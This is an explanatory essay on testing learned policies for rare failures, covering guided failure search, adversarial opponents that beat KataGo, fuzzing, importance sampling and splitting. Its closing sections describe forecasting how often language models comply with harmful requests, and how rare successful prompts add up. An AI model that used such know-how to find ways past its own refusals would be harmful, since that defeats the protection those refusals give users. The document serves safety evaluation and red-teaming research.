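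The policies in an ensemble may all miss the correct action. At the roadworks, the best policy for environment A chooses the left lane and the best policy for B chooses the right lane, but neither chooses to stop. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in such cases no method can construct the best policy by combining the actions that are best in each possible environment.

Using a method called LEEP, researchers trained four policies together. Each policy learned from a different random sample of the training levels and received a penalty for straying from the combined policy. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. A plain ensemble, tested in two of the games, did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Ensembles can therefore improve the average return on new levels, but these results don't show how often the worst failures occurred.

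Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a warning. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images and 51% of images showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. If some driving policies steered left at the roadworks and others steered right, the car could respond by stopping. This check would have given no warning in CoinRun if every agent in the ensemble had learned to run right.

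## Searching for the situations in which a policy fails

In failure search, testers run a policy in many situations and concentrate on the kinds it handles worst. Testing one policy from an ensemble this way may reveal even a fault that every policy in the ensemble shares. A program chooses a configuration, which is everything about the test that the tester controls, such as the route, the weather and the positions of other cars. It then runs the policy, scores how close the run came to failure, and uses the scores so far to choose the next configuration.

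Random testing ignores the scores and draws each configuration independently, so it encounters a rare failure about as often as training does. A guided search can find one in far fewer runs. But those runs don't resemble ordinary use, so the share that fail isn't the policy's usual failure rate.

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe a DeepMind search for the configuration in which a policy has the lowest expected return. The search uses only the results of runs, without knowledge of the simulator's internals. They report that guided searches found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed entirely.

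### What to follow when a run only passes or fails

Suppose a test course has 20 gates, each open or closed, and the policy crashes in only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. If testers learn only whether the policy crashed, all the other combinations look the same, and random testing needs about a million runs on average. Suppose instead that each run also gives them a distance from failure, which shrinks with each additional gate that matches the crashing combination. They can then change one gate at a time, keep the changes that reduce the distance, and reach the crash in at most 21 runs.

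*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "miss distance" for a measure of how close a run came to failure. For two aircraft, it is the shortest distance between them during the flight. If no miss distance is available, the method gives every run without a failure the same large penalty. The method still works in principle, but the penalty doesn't show which of two safe runs came closer to failure.

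A badly chosen miss distance can mislead the search. A car passing a row of parked cars with 40 centimetres to spare has a small miss distance, although it may be in no danger. A car that hasn't detected a pedestrian 40 metres ahead has a large one until the last few seconds. A search guided only by distance could spend all its time on the parked cars.

Testers can also search for runs with a low return, which may indicate trouble even without a crash. They can favour configurations where a small change has a large effect on the return, or runs that look unlike any earlier run. If the policy almost never fails, they can start with a weaker version that fails more often and work up to the finished one. They can also train a second network on earlier runs to predict failures, which the next section covers.

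### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues at DeepMind searched for failures in agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. The agents had reached human-level average performance on randomly generated mazes. The researchers kept the agents fixed and optimised the maze layout to make them fail. They found mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all, including some surprisingly simple ones.

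Kohli and colleagues plot how often an agent fails on each maze. The probability of failure is low on most mazes but close to 1 on a small fraction of them. Random sampling almost never produces one of these high-failure mazes, so an agent could pass a long random test and still fail nearly every time in a particular maze.

A difficult maze might defeat even the best possible agent, so the researchers removed walls from the mazes they had found. They could remove many of the walls and the agents still failed at a high rate. An agent with human-level skill should find the goal in a maze with few walls, so the failing agents' regret in these simpler mazes is large.

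Ruderman and colleagues also found that agents tended to fail in the same mazes, even when their network architectures were very different. This suggests that the failures came more from something the agents shared, such as the training task or the program that generated the mazes, than from the random seed of one run. The result concerns one kind of task from 2018 and 2019, but Langosco and colleagues later found the same pattern in CoinRun, where agents with different seeds all ran past the coin.

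Some failures in mazes are common enough to find without a search. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) trained navigation policies on several kinds of generated map. The policy with the most varied training still ran out of time in 19.1% of mazes, so testing it on a few dozen random mazes would expose the problem. It reacted to its current sensor readings and had no memory, so it couldn't commit to a long detour when something blocked the direct path.

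A developer also can't tell from one bad maze what to fix. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes a method for finding a feature that separates the environments an agent handles well from those it handles badly. For a navigation agent called DD-PPO, the top feature was the share of positions in the target's room from which the target is visible. The agent's success rate was 28.5 points lower in the worse group of environments when they were split by this feature. For another agent, Uni-NaVid, the top feature was how much of the shortest path the agent has to cover before the target first comes into view, and the gap was 37.3 points. Because the two agents had different main weaknesses, a test built around one agent's weakness might miss the other's, unlike the DeepMind mazes.

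### The most likely path to a collision

A search for any failure will often find an absurd one. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the tester's lane at the last moment, and no policy could avoid the collision. Their method, adaptive stress testing, therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

At each time step t, the simulator draws a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another pilot. A model gives its probability (or probability density) p(xₜ | sₜ) in the current state sₜ. The search looks for the disturbances that maximise

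p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

among all sequences that end in failure.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reinforcement learning problem, in which the learning agent chooses the disturbances and the policy under test is part of its environment. At every step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, it receives a bonus if the run failed and a penalty equal to the miss distance if it didn't. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent gets the highest return by causing the most likely failure, provided the bonus is large enough to make up for the low rewards from unlikely disturbances.

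For example, suppose one path to a collision needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in a million, and another needs three disturbances, each with a probability of one in 50. If the paths are otherwise equally likely, the second has a probability of one in 125,000. The natural logarithms of its disturbance probabilities add up to −11.7, compared with −13.8 for the first, so the search ranks the path with three slightly unusual disturbances above the path with one extremely rare disturbance.

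The researchers applied the method to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) estimates that jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. At 75 million flight hours a year, that is about one every nine years, so nobody can evaluate a new system by waiting for accidents. The designers of ACAS X computed its policy by dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each state from a probabilistic model of the encounter, rather than training it by trial and error. But the policy still maximises an average, so it can have the same kind of rare failure.

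Lee and colleagues could run a prototype of ACAS X but could not see its internal state. Their search therefore controlled the simulator's random seed at each step. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

To choose among seeds, it used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in programs that play Go. From each point in the flight, the search picks the seed x with the highest value of

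Q(x) + c √(ln N / N(x)),

where Q(x) is the average return after choosing x, N(x) is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited that point, and c is a constant. The second term is large for seeds that the search has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle too early on the first promising path. From time to time it adds a new seed, and beyond the part of the flight it has explored, it picks seeds at random.

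The researchers counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. In encounters between three aircraft, they found them in 25 out of 100. When they gave random simulation the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, it found none. (The 18% is a success rate for the search and not a risk to passengers, because the aircraft started out on courses likely to bring them close together and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres.)

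Some of the failures came from timing. In the simulator, pilots take five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one encounter, ACAS X instructed the higher aircraft to climb, but during those five seconds that aircraft passed below the other one, and it then began to climb towards it. In a few encounters between three aircraft, all three received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. Aircraft coordinate in pairs to decide which climbs and which descends, and in rare cases each of the three receives conflicting messages from the other two. The ACAS X team already knew about this fault and was working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

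A policy can be safer than its predecessor on average but worse in some rare encounters. Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side, looking for encounters where only one of them failed. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had lowered the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. The search found 28 flight paths, from ten starting points, in which only ACAS X had a near-collision, and 39 paths, from 22 starting points, in which only TCAS did. ACAS X tends to issue its instructions later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

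The most likely path to failure may account for very little of the total risk. Suppose one path has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand others each have a probability of one in ten million. A search for the most likely path would return the first, but the others together are a hundred times as likely. Fixing only the first path would reduce the total risk by about 1%.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters they searched, and they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds, can rule out failures, but it usually requires a simplified model of the system. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) presents stress testing as a way to find failures without simplifying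 the scenario.

### Five search methods against random testing

Fuzzing is a software testing method that automatically generates many altered inputs to try to make a program misbehave. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods for learned policies with random testing. Each method had 12 hours to test a policy on each of three tasks, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times.

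In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground. In the simulator CARLA, the task is driving, and a configuration consists of 66 numbers that describe the route, the weather and the other vehicles. The researchers chose policies that seldom fail. On 1,000 random configurations, the failure rates were 1.1% for MountainCar, 1.6% for BipedalWalker and 7.2% for CARLA. The researchers call every failure a crash, even if the car only ran out of time.

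Some configurations are impossible for any policy, so Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same configuration. These second policies failed on 0%, 0% and 2.5% of random configurations. The check is a practical substitute for measuring regret, since one success shows that the configuration was solvable. But it discards every situation in which both policies fail, even if they fail because of a fault they share. If both policies had been CoinRun agents that always ran right, the check would have discarded most of the cases that revealed the problem.

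The table below gives the average number of crashes each method found. The last column gives the average number of groups when the CARLA crashes are classified by what the car did.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Kinds of crash in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
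| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, and on MountainCar it found only 2% fewer crashes than the best method. Its main advantage is speed. On BipedalWalker, it ran 445,000 tests in 12 hours, while QDFuzz ran 132,000 because choosing good tests takes computing time. G-Model, which trains a generative network to produce unusual configurations, ran 101,000. QDFuzz's tests were more likely to end in a crash, at 5.6% compared with 1.8% for random tests. Many published methods were never compared with random testing, so their reported crash counts may be weak evidence of whether the guidance helped.

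In CARLA, guidance seems to matter more. 15% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 7% of random tests. The simulator is slow, so each method ran only about 2,000 tests. MDPFuzz's crash count varied between runs by more than half of its average, and QDFuzz's by more than two-thirds, so the order of the methods in CARLA is uncertain after five runs.

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA but the fewest kinds, while G-Model found about five times as many kinds with fewer crashes. MDPFuzz runs fast and concentrates on areas where small changes matter, so it tends to find one weak spot and return to it. This is useful to a developer who wants to know quickly whether a release has a serious fault, but G-Model is better for listing separate faults. The number of kinds depends on how a clustering algorithm groups the crashes, and it varied a lot between runs, so small differences in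 it mean little.

The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting configurations, so each must have missed most of what the others found. Kang and colleagues reasonably recommend combining the methods, but the small overlap suggests that all six together still missed many failures.

### What retraining on the crashes achieved

Kang and colleagues then tested whether a policy improves when it trains on its own crashes. They did this only for BipedalWalker, because retraining the CARLA policy would have taken more than a month. They mixed steps from crashes with nine times as many steps from ordinary training, weighted each crash step ten times as heavily, and ran the search again on the retrained policy.

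Training the policy on QDFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes QDFuzz then found by 41.5%. But the policy's failure rate on the 1,000 random configurations rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, and MDPFuzz found 30.7% more crashes, so the policy had apparently become worse in situations QDFuzz doesn't test. Similarly, random testing found 47.8% more crashes after training on CureFuzz's crashes.

SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes on this task, but those crashes were the most useful training data. After the policy was trained on them, every method found fewer crashes, with reductions of 2.0% to 79.5%. The researchers suggest that this is because SeqDivFuzz discards runs that resemble earlier ones, which leaves a varied set. Variety may therefore matter more than quantity for repairing a policy, though this is one experiment on one robot.

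The failure rate on random configurations stayed at 1.6% even then. About 14 of the 16 failures were in configurations that the policy had handled before retraining. So in ordinary conditions, the policy had mostly exchanged its old failures for new ones. (A change from 16 failures to 13 or 19 in 1,000 tests could also easily be chance, which makes the small gains and losses of the other methods hard to interpret.)

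### Opponents trained to win

In a game, the situations a policy meets depend on its opponent, so a tester can look for failures by training an opponent to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It gets stronger as it examines more positions before each move, and at 4,096 positions it is already much stronger than any human.

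The opponent played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training it could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A beginner loses every game to KataGo, so the opponent would have learned almost nothing from wins and losses alone. The researchers therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

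The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting a weakness in how KataGo decided when to end the game. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, after which the opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new opponent against the repaired program and found that KataGo also badly misjudges certain large groups of stones that form a ring, which is a more serious weakness.

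The second opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. KataGo usually predicted a more than 99% chance of winning until shortly before it lost the group, often just one move before. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The same opponent loses to amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by being better at Go.

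KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions of this kind. The existing opponent soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the improved program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in more detail in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's own method of training on known positions, which reduced the original opponent's win rate to 0%. That opponent was then trained further against the defended program, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the program, and its win rate rose to 92%. A different opponent, trained with 6% of that computing, won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It exploited a weakness unrelated to rings.

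For the second defence, the researchers repeated a cycle nine times, training an opponent to beat the program and then training the program to beat that opponent. The final program won almost every game against each opponent it had trained against. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. That opponent won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions, so the defence had some value. Another new opponent, trained with 26% as much computation as the program, still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions.

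The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the convolutional networks that most Go programs use. These networks process the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached professional strength but lost 78% of games to an opponent trained against it, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. The original opponent, which had never played a transformer, also won 2.5% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move.

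The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither will exploit the mistake, so it seldom leads to a loss in training. This explanation fits the evidence but is untested, because all the programs they trained used self-play. The newest version of KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024, and it lost 56% of games when searching 65,536 positions per move. KataGo's training included more positions with rings each time somebody found a new variant, so later versions may be considerably harder to beat.

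In all three cases, the defence worked much better against known opponents than against new ones. Similarly, the BipedalWalker policy improved on the tests that had supplied its training data and often got worse on others. A developer who repairs a policy therefore needs to search for failures again, preferably with a different method, because passing the old tests is weak evidence that the fault is gone.

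### Would these situations ever arise?

A sceptic could accept these results but object that the situations are artificial, because a search with enough computing power can find a situation that defeats almost any given policy. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did. If a situation doesn't come up in years of play by enthusiasts and professionals, perhaps nobody needs to worry about it.

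The aircraft results partly support the objection. Several of the near-collisions required a pilot to do the opposite of what ACAS X instructed, or to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these cases extremely unlikely, and even less likely than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings pilots receive about nearby traffic. They couldn't say whether aircraft would ever reach the starting positions of one encounter. They also point out that making ACAS X intervene earlier to prevent such cases would cause more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights, so fixing an implausible failure can make the policy worse.

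Later results in Go count against the objection. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the opponent's games and learned to beat KataGo without computer help. Playing under normal conditions on a public server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that the team didn't run. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. People could hardly have done this against different programs if the weakness had depended on one exact sequence of moves.

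Human replication shows that people can bring about the situation on purpose, but not that it arises by accident, and how little was heard of it before 2022 suggests that it seldom did. This distinction hardly matters for a policy that somebody has a reason to defeat, because the failure stops being rare once the weakness is known. For an aircraft system, the risk depends on how often the situation arises by accident, because the pilots all want to avoid a collision. Driving falls in between, because most road users want to avoid a crash but a fraudster might cause one for the insurance money.

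The objection also assumes that a situation that is rare in testing is rare in use. Random sampling almost never produced the mazes that defeated DeepMind's agents, but that rarity came from the program that generated the mazes. A designer could easily build a simple layout with few walls that the program would hardly ever produce, and if real buildings looked like that, the agent would fail often. Lee and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking their two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar data from all US airspace. Few other fields have such a model, and without one, a search for the most likely failure has to rely on the tester's assumptions about which situations are likely.

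Testers can also allow only legal moves, as Wang and colleagues did, or require a second policy to succeed, as Kang and colleagues did. These limits remove impossible tests but leave many very unlikely ones. An unlikely failure may still be worth fixing if it reveals a fault that affects other situations too, as the conflicting messages between three aircraft did.

Whether a failure is too rare to matter also depends on how often people use the policy, as the taxi fleet showed. A failure search might take only hours to find a crash that ordinary testing would probably miss, but the tester would still have to estimate separately whether the fleet will have one every 100 days or every 100 years.

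## Estimating the probability of failures that have not been seen

### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails on a share p of trips, and the trips are independent, it completes N trips without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to e^(−pN), which is about 5% when pN is 3. A clean record of N trips therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about

p = 3/N.

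After a thousand trips without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is about 0.3% per trip. At that rate, a taxi fleet making a million trips a day would have about 3,000 crashes a day.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

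The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independent of the other miles, and that the test miles resemble the miles people will later travel. If the developers change the software halfway through, the earlier miles are strictly evidence about a different policy. The calculation is also a best case, because it assumes the cars never fail. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so it would probably fail the test.

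Estimating a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. If a policy fails with probability p, the relative standard error of an estimate from N independent tests is √((1 − p)/(Np)). Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) use this formula in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to explain why random testing is so slow. As with the gradient estimates, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100 million tests if the failure rate is one in a million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far, and about 96 deaths would occur.

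*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, where Kalra and Paddock worked, and two companies based their mileage estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection applies to RAND's estimate that a fleet would need five billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, but not to the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial formula above. However, a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 44 deaths in five billion miles, and Kalra and Paddock consider the normal approximation usable above 30 deaths. A better formula would probably change the five-billion-mile estimate without making the test practical.

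The difficulty arises only for very rare outcomes. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a driving policy crashes no more often than they do.

### Testing more where failure is likely

Importance sampling, which Frank and colleagues used to study broken telecommunications links, can greatly reduce the number of tests. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use, and f(x) the probability that the policy fails in it. For any other distribution Q that gives every dangerous situation some chance, the failure rate is

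p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

Testers can therefore draw situations from Q, weight each failure x by P(x)/Q(x), and divide the sum of the weights by the number of tests. On average, the result equals the true probability of failure.

Suppose a car fails only at a certain kind of junction. It meets that junction on one trip in 10,000 and fails there 1% of the time, so it fails on one trip in a million. If testers use the junction in half of 20,000 tests, they can expect 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is also one in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, the same as after 100 million random tests.

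Dense reinforcement learning, Liu and Feng's method for testing vehicles, also concentrates on dangerous moments. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes tests in which a real car drives on a test track among virtual traffic. The researchers trained the virtual drivers only on critical moments in traffic data, such as somebody running a red light, so the virtual drivers create emergencies far more often than real drivers do.

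This made testing thousands of times faster on tracks imitating city streets and a highway. The article also reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which would be a factor of ten thousand. To turn the resulting crashes into a crash rate, testers still need to know how often real drivers behave that way. Errors in the traffic data would carry over into the estimate, no matter how many tests they ran.

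### When the sampler misses a failure region

Importance sampling can go badly wrong if Q gives some dangerous situations only a tiny probability. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a case with two separate failure regions. As an example, suppose a drone flies in gusts whose strength follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where gusts from the left are positive and gusts from the right are negative. The drone crashes in gusts above 4 or below −3, which make up about one gust in 720.

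A tester who knows only about the danger from the left might centre the test gusts on 4. Half of them would crash the drone, and the estimate would quickly settle at about one in 32,000, which is 44 times too low. A test gust below −3 would be more than seven standard deviations from the new centre and would occur about once in 800 billion tests. Its weight would be so large that the estimate would jump far above the true rate. The formula is right on average only because of these jumps, which are too rare to expect in practice.

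Arief and colleagues prove that the individual results are likely to look reasonably consistent here even though the estimate is far too low. Testers usually judge an estimate by how much those results vary, so they would get no warning of the error.

One proposed method instead estimates an upper bound on the probability of failure. It trains a network to predict which situations might be dangerous, and adjusts the network's threshold until it rules out only situations milder in every respect than a test the policy has passed. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the remaining situations. A poor network makes the bound too high, which is safer than making it too low. However, the bound is guaranteed to hold only if making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for the strength of a gust from one side, but doubtful for a car in traffic,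 where a pedestrian who steps out earlier may be easier to avoid.

### Learning from weaker agents where the strong one fails

Often nobody knows in advance which situations are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the dangerous situations in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a humanoid started in a random posture and failed if it fell.

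The researchers trained the predictor on records from earlier in the agent's training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often, because the finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it for another 300,000 would produce about three failures, with a 7% chance of none. The earlier records already existed, so using them required no extra episodes. The predictor received the starting conditions and the stage of training, and estimated the probability of failure.

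The predictor needs to be roughly right about which postures are more dangerous than others, so the method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. It can be wrong about how often the finished agent fails. If it overestimated every probability a hundredfold, the same postures would still rank as the most dangerous, and the weights would correct the estimated failure rate.

To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. Estimating the failure rate requires a wider spread of tests. The variance of the importance-sampling estimate depends on the sum of P(x)² f(x)/Q(x), which is smallest when

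Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x).

Suppose two postures are equally common, and the agent falls 1% of the time from one and 0.01% from the other. The rule is to test the riskier posture ten times as often. Testing it a hundred times as often, in proportion to the risk, would leave so few tests of the safer posture that each fall there would have a large weight in the estimate. In this example, the estimate would be no more precise than one from testing both postures equally often.

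The table shows how many episodes it takes to find one failure (for the median of five agents) and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid, one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving, failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid, failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

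The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure took six minutes instead of 77 hours, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster. The number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate fell by a factor of about 14 in driving and 34 for the humanoid. This reduction is smaller because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

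A simpler method was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent, far fewer than random testing. It found no failures in one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starting postures, though it still failed from others.

The researchers also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. By the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the researchers could only pick one of those at random. Testing with the predictor soon identified the weaker versions, and the version chosen this way was more than three times as reliable as one chosen through random testing.

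Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates must have covered all the important failures, since neglecting one kind would have made the results vary wildly. Arief and colleagues' theorem weakens this argument, because the variation may not show up in any realistic number of tests. Uesato and colleagues have better evidence from running 20 million random episodes of the humanoid and five million of driving, where the failure rates they measured agreed with the predictor's estimates. The method therefore seems to have found the failures that mattered in these two tasks.

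Nobody could run that check on a physical car. A fault that appears only late in training, perhaps because the agent has learned a new manoeuvre, would also be missing from the older records. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the risk in some situations. They suggest also running random tests and using those results if they contain several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps only with failures common enough for random tests to find.

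### Reaching a rare failure in likelier steps

Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into a series of more common events. It needs a score for each run, such as the shortest distance between two cars. Suppose one run in ten brings the cars within 20 metres, one in ten of those brings them within ten metres, and so on, with a collision as the sixth step. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and testers can measure each factor of 0.1 with a moderate number of runs.

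After each step, the testers discard the safer runs and copy the rest. They vary the copies at random, but keep a variation only if it is at least as dangerous as the current level. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used this method to estimate how often a network's output violates a given requirement. They stop once the estimated probability falls below a chosen threshold, because the search would never end if no violation were possible.

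The number of runs needed grows with 1/p for random testing, but roughly with the logarithm of 1/p for splitting. When p is one in a million, that logarithm is about 14. But the copies all descend from runs that looked dangerous early on. If a run that leads to failure looks safe at first, as in the earlier example of a car that hasn't detected a pedestrian, the testers may discard it at the start. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting, like importance sampling, can therefore underestimate the risk without any sign of trouble.

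Norden and colleagues combined splitting with importance sampling to test OpenPilot, a commercial system that steers and brakes on highways under a driver's supervision. In simulated traffic, they estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that random testing would need. By then, customers had driven more than ten million miles with OpenPilot, which would imply about 8,000 failures at that rate, but the researchers knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Perhaps drivers intervened in time, or the simulated traffic was harsher than real traffic. The study is good evidence that the method works on a complete driving system, but it doesn't reliably show how often OpenPilot fails on the road.

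### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can use extrapolation to estimate the probability of failure even if no test has failed. They score how close each test came to failure, then use the pattern among the highest scores to forecast how high scores would go in a much larger number of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's language models.

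A language model may refuse a harmful request almost every time and still comply occasionally. Let p be the probability that it complies with a particular prompt. Jones and colleagues convert this to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern in the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for many distributions

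ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

once ψ is high enough. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n will exceed.

In the invented example below, testers measured the scores in the first two rows on a set of 1,000 prompts. The score rises by 0.5 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so they estimate the last two rows by assuming the pattern continues.

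| Number of prompts | Highest score expected | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

None of the 1,000 prompts worked more than about 1% of the time, but the testers should expect a set of 100,000 to include one that works about 20% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts asking how to make dangerous substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. A few forecasts must have been far off, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

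Those figures concern the probability of one exact response, which was usually tiny. A more realistic test sampled many responses to each prompt and checked them for a telltale word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted when some prompt would produce the word in more than half of its responses.

Low probabilities on individual prompts can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found it can be high even when no single prompt is likely to succeed.

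All of these tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source. The tests didn't cover cases where users start asking for different things, or where attackers change their prompts after seeing which ones fail.

### A kind of input that the test set lacks

The forecast can fail even when both sets come from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast from 250 others.

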